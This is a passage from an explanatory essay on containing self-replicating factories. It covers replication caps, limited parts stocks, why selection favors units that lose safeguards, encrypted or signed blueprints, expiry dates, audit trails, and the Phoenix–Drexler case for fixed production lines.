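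A cap does not reduce output until the system reaches it. After that, an owner who wants more factories has to start another seed, which gives people a chance to refuse. A low cap also makes failure less serious. A system with a cap of six generations and a one-year doubling time would have at most 127 factories. The crews in the earlier examples could remove that many even if every counter failed on the same day.

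A limited stock of parts caps the number of machines without a counter. In the demonstration that the NASA team proposed, one robot would start with a depot holding parts for six more. After two generations there would be seven robots and no parts left. A faulty robot could not push the total past seven, because it could not make the parts. The team also wanted bolts instead of glue or welds, so that the robots could take one another apart and repeat the demonstration. Bolts would also help removal crews, but they would make it easier for someone to reassemble a factory.

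### Why units without limits come to dominate

The NASA team warned that if one machine began to concentrate on copying itself and neglected its other work, its descendants might soon dominate the population. This can happen without any plan or wish on the machine's part, as long as its copies inherit the trait.

Suppose 1,000 factories spend half their capacity on products and double every two years, while one faulty factory spends all its capacity on replication and doubles every year. After 20 years, about half of all the factories will be descendants of the faulty one. A cap on replication makes a faulty factory's advantage larger. If 2,047 factories have reached their limit and one has lost its counter, only that one keeps reproducing. With a one-year doubling time, its descendants outnumber the rest in about 11 years.

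When a safeguard slows reproduction, units that lose it grow faster than those that keep it. Mandell and colleagues criticised earlier ways of containing bacteria for this reason. The remedy is to design the safeguard so that losing it harms the unit. The Foresight Guidelines recommend routing control signals throughout a device, so that no part of it works independently. In a factory, the mechanism that removes a cell from the tail could also be the only one that can start the copier.

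Plant breeders have tried to build similar limits into crops. Freitas and Merkle describe tobacco plants with one gene that kills their seeds and another that suppresses the first. The plants reproduce normally among themselves. If they cross with ordinary tobacco, the two genes separate and the seeds cannot grow. So-called terminator genes in other crops have had only limited success.

The NASA team argued that selection would also tend to favor machines that repaired others of their own kind, and machines that falsely signaled kinship to get repairs they were not entitled to. Factories that check one another's counters should therefore open the casing and look at the counter directly, since a faulty unit that happened to report a healthy counter would survive and multiply.

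The team suggested that when too many machines were nearby, a machine might become infertile, stop working, or report to a central plant for dismantling. This rule would not hold back production while machines were scarce, but it would limit density rather than total numbers. One factory per square kilometre would still allow about 149 million on the Earth's land. Selection would also weaken the rule, because units that ignored it would leave more descendants than units that obeyed it.

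### Encrypted blueprints, expiry dates and audit trails

Selection can act only if altered machines still work. The Foresight Guidelines therefore recommend encrypting the blueprint so that any copying error turns it into nonsense. An error should then produce no factory at all, rather than one that might ignore its cap. The encryption has to spread each error across the whole file. Many common methods would scramble only a small block around it. A simpler alternative is for each new factory to calculate a checksum, a short number derived from the whole blueprint, and start only if it matches the original's.

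The drawback is wasted copies. If one bit in a trillion is wrong, about 24 per cent of copies of NASA's 272-billion-bit description will contain an error. Error-correcting codes could repair most of these copies before they go to waste.

Encryption does not protect a blueprint from deliberate changes, since every factory must hold the key to read it. Designers could add a digital signature, which a factory can check but only the holder of a separate, secret key can create. A controller able to find and bypass a hidden off switch could probably bypass this check too.

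Expiry dates are easy to misjudge. Suppose factories copy themselves fast enough to double their number every year if none ever stopped. If each factory expires three years after it starts, the doubling time rises only from 12 months to about 15, because each copy gets its own three years. The population would shrink only if factories expired in less than about 17 months, and owners would then be scrapping good equipment constantly.

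A single shutdown date for the whole system is much stronger, because a factory built the day before stops with the rest. It could also cut off everyone who depends on the products. Owners could extend the date by sending a signed message each year, so the system would shut down if they went bankrupt or lost control of it. The safeguard fails if someone sets the clocks back, so the factories should get the date from an outside source or use a component that physically wears out.

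An audit trail is a record of each replication: which factory built the copy, when, where and with what serial number. It costs little to keep, but it does not stop replication by itself. Removal crews could use it as an inventory, though it would be no more reliable than the controller's other records. Designers can make it more useful by linking it to an artificial input. If the supplier sends parts only to factories listed in a register kept outside the system, a factory that does not register receives none.

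### Production without self-contained replicators

All these safeguards assume that someone builds machines able to reproduce. In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), Chris Phoenix and Eric Drexler argued that molecular manufacturing, which Drexler had earlier expected to rely on tiny self-replicating machines, does not require anyone to build a self-contained replicator. They also argued that productive systems do not need the ability to move about, use natural resources or mutate.

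Jacobstein, who included their argument in the Guidelines, defines an autonomous replicator as a device that contains both the equipment and the instructions to build another like itself. A factory can avoid being one by dividing the work among fixed, specialised machines. Some make small parts, and others join these into larger ones, in stages up to finished products. A machine removed from the line would not work on its own.

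Output can still grow exponentially. The line can make equipment for a second line, which people install and connect to power, materials and instructions. The two lines can then equip two more. The machinery may still be a self-replicating production system, but the smallest unit that can reproduce is an entire plant, which is much harder to hide or carry away than a mobile robot. People also have to approve each new site.

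Foresight Institute's *Self-replicating machines and risk* objects that self-replication is a poor measure of danger. It compares two imaginary tabletop factories. The first makes its own blocks from acetylene, a simple gas, and builds products from them. The second only assembles ready-made blocks, which is perhaps a tenth of the work. The second could probably copy itself quite easily, while the first would need about 100 times as much mechanism to do so. Yet a hostile government would learn far more from the first.

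The objection is right about misuse, and shows why a ban on anything that can copy itself might cover a harmless machine and miss a dangerous one. Simple robots that resemble the assembler already exist, and Science News Explores' *How to prevent the robot replication apocalypse* describes some made of small pieces that connect magnetically. But the objection matters less for stopping growth, because a machine that assembles supplied blocks stops multiplying when the blocks run out.

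Phoenix and Drexler also thought there would be little incentive to build dangerous replicators. This is the weakest part of their case, because the incentive is strong in space, where deliveries are slow and expensive. Defense One's *Why Self-propagating Robots Are the Future of Space* (2022), an article sponsored by Lockheed Martin, quotes a director at the company who expects robots far from Earth to mine materials, maintain themselves and build parts without people. Lockheed Martin, which hopes to make this possible by 2050, has an interest in selling such systems, but the NASA team wanted much the same from its lunar machines, including the ability to find their own materials and decide when to build duplicates. Ellery thinks the economic value is so high that people are unlikely to give up the technology.

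On Earth, roads, power lines and suppliers make fixed plants cheaper for most purposes, but people have still proposed mobile ones. In 1956 Edward Moore imagined a floating factory that would extract minerals from the sea and multiply into millions, each regularly returning to shore with its products. Dyson pointed out that the factories would collide and that wrecks would pile up along the coast.

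Military owners have a different reason to want mobile, self-sufficient factories. Germany scattered its ball-bearing plants after the raids on Schweinfurt, and an owner who expected attacks on a self-replicating system might prefer many small factories that could move and rebuild one another. A credible plan for removing factories could therefore encourage the designs that are hardest to remove. Governments could reduce this danger by agreeing, before anyone builds such a system, to ban mobile units that carry a complete seed while allowing large fixed plants under inspection. Jacobstein warns that even a 99.99 per cent effective ban would leave the technology to the few who ignored it, so inspectors would still have to search for hidden factories.
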